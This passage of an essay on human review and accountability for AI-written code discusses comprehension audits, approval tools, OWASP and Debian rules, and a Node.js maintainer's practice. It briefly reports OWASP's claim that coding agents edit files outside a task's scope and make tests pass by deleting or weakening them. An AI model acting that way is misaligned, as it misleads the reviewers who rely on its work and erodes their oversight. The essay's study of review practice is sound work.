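The drop for fleet accounts also depends on which projects are in the sample. In repositories that were active throughout, people still reviewed 44% of fleet pull requests in June 2026. The researchers defined these accounts by volume alone, so their pull requests may not be AI-written.

### An oral exam for the developers

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing people directly on whether they understand the code, because counting comments cannot establish this. In a *comprehension audit*, independent auditors choose a piece of work, which may include hundreds of pull requests, and study it without telling the people responsible. They then call those people to a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, with too little notice for them to cram.

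The auditors ask what the work does, why the team designed it that way and how it fails. The developers can use tools to find and display code, but must answer without AI help. Each important question needs a good answer from at least one person in the room. Developers don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry can.

The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause the release of anything that depends on the work until the team can show that it understands the work. The auditors grade the team's understanding, not the quality of the work. The company may not punish individuals for a poor result.

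The paper illustrates this with a fictional case, which Claude Fable drafted and the researchers edited. A team has built a system that runs experiments and automatically promotes the best model to a queue that other teams use. The lead explains the design well and says the ranking excludes any run that stops early. An auditor asks to see where the code does this. The code instead fills in those runs' missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so a broken run could win. Nobody in the room knows whether one has. Someone had reviewed every pull request, and all the tests had passed.

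Random audits can reveal a widespread loss of understanding quite cheaply. If a quarter of a company's work would fail, 17 audits will almost certainly include a failure:

```
1 − 0.75^17 ≈ 0.99
```

At a failure rate of 5%, the same confidence requires 90 audits. The researchers propose a pilot of 22, which they estimate would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time. Each audit would therefore take auditors about 45 hours, which might be reasonable for work on a frontier model but would be far too much for the shop.

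The larger problem is that nobody has tried it. The pilot would measure whether auditors agree on grades and whether the schedule is realistic, but not whether teams that pass ship fewer faults. An ordinary company could try something smaller. For example, a colleague could spend 15 minutes asking Berg what else uses `order_tax` and what happens when a customer returns one item.

### Questions a coding tool could ask

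A tool could also test the person who is about to approve a change. It could run the old and new versions, find an input on which they disagree, and ask for a prediction:

```
A customer buys three items taxed at 0.335 each,
then returns them one at a time.
Tax charged:   ____
Tax refunded:  ____
```

Berg would probably enter 1.02 twice. The tool would then run the code and show 1.01 and 1.02. A wrong answer is useful because it reveals the new rounding rule and the refund error to someone who can act on them. The displayed values come from running the program, so they don't depend on the agent's account of it.

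People could get the answers from another agent. If the question appeared on every change, people would also tend to dismiss it, much as Claude Code users nearly always approve permission prompts. It would make more sense to ask only on a small sample of changes and on edits to protected files.

Some tools are designed to build the user's understanding during the work. In 2025, Anthropic added a "Learning" style to Claude Code, which leaves small pieces of code for the user to write. This looks promising because Shen and Tamkin found that people who stayed mentally involved learned more, but they tested a chat assistant, not this feature. Most users of Rasoi's map felt more confident in their understanding, but nobody checked whether that confidence was justified. A fair test would give developers agent-written changes with and without the feature, then ask them a month later to find a planted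 fault in the same code without AI.

### The case for a human reader

The security organisation OWASP would reject most of Monperrus's proposal. Its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* says that every AI-generated change needs a human owner, and that a developer must review, understand and approve the change before it is merged. It also says that teams shouldn't accept an AI's approval as a substitute, or skip review because "the AI is usually right".

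OWASP's reasons are that agents often edit files outside the scope of a task, and that they get tests to pass by deleting them or weakening what they check. Reviewers concentrate on the change they expected and miss the other edits, which OWASP calls "the most common review failure mode in agentic coding". OWASP gives no data for that claim, but the description fits the tax edit well. This failure is also a reason not to rely on human reviewers. OWASP recommends reviewing every file individually and having automatic checks flag unexpected ones. The automatic checks would help whether or not a person reads the rest.

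OWASP also publishes the *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*, a list of testable requirements with three levels of strictness. At level 1, the baseline for every system, its appendix on AI-assisted coding (*付録 C*) requires human review of all AI-generated code and forbids agents from approving, merging or deploying their own output. This description is based on the Japanese translation, which may not match the released version 1.0.

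Debian, a volunteer project that makes a widely used operating system, voted on the question in August. Its *General Resolution* (2026) offered eight proposals, from a ban on AI-assisted contributions to fairly permissive guidelines. According to Debian's published count (2026), 287 of the 425 voters preferred the winner, "Responsible Use of Generative AI", to the ban, and 115 preferred the ban.

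The winning text expects contributors to understand, review and test AI-assisted work before submitting it, and holds them to the same standards as for any other work. It encourages but doesn't require them to disclose their use of AI. Debian doesn't require a second reader, so contributors can meet the review requirement by carefully reading their own agent's code. The nuclear standard would still require someone else to check it.

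In Adventures in Nodeland's *The Human in the Loop* (2026), a maintainer of Node.js, which runs a large share of the world's web servers, argues from his own experience that a person should review every change. He has AI write most of his fixes, dozens in a few months, and reviews every line that ships. For a security fix, he checks whether it fixes the vulnerability and whether it is the right approach. Review now limits how much he can ship, and he thinks it should. He admits that he has shipped contributions he didn't fully understand, and says the bugs in them were harder to fix later.

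This is one expert's experience from January, and he doesn't compare it with projects where developers read fewer of the changes. But a missed fault in Node.js can affect a huge number of people, so even someone who wants to end mandatory review for routine changes could agree with his practice.

### Answering for code that nobody read

OWASP, Debian and the Node.js maintainer all want the same named person to read a change (*inspection*) and answer for it if it goes wrong (*accountability*). The maintainer says he would stop being responsible for his code if he stopped reviewing it.

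But his users would surely still hold him responsible for a security hole in code he hadn't read, though he would lose his grounds for vouching for the code. People often answer for work they haven't inspected. Most programs include libraries that nobody on the team has read, and a head of engineering answers for thousands of changes by other people. This can work if the person has real control, such as the power to set the tests, limit what agents may edit and stop a release.

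Without that control, accountability just gives the company someone to blame. Bodkin and colleagues cite Madeleine Elish's term for this, the *moral crumple zone*, in which a person takes the blame for a system they can't understand or control. If Berg has to approve 200 agent-written changes a day, he has about two minutes for each. When customers complain about the tax, the shop can name Berg as the approver, but his approval did nothing to prevent the mistake.

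Accountability may still encourage people to inspect changes. The same researchers cite a 1996 experiment by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable checked an automated system more. But the effect depended on how people saw their own role, and having their name in a form may not make them feel accountable.

An automated reviewer can inspect a change without being accountable for it. Monperrus replies that scanners and test servers already block releases without a named person responsible for each decision. The comparison is only partly fair, because a scanner applies written rules that people can look up, while an agent's approval is a judgement that may differ the next time. But his point shows that a team doesn't need a person's name on each approval. It can name an owner for each part of the system, let agents approve routine changes there, and expect the owner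 to be able to explain how that part works.

An "Approve" button records a name without showing whether that person read the change. A tool could keep the facts apart:

```
Owner:           J. Berg (checkout and tax)
Code read by:    nobody
Checked by:      unchanged tests, automated review
Last explained:  12 August, without AI; unsure about refunds
```

The shop could decide from this that Berg needs to spend an afternoon studying the refund code. If its rules had forced him to approve the change without reading it, his name would be on the second line.
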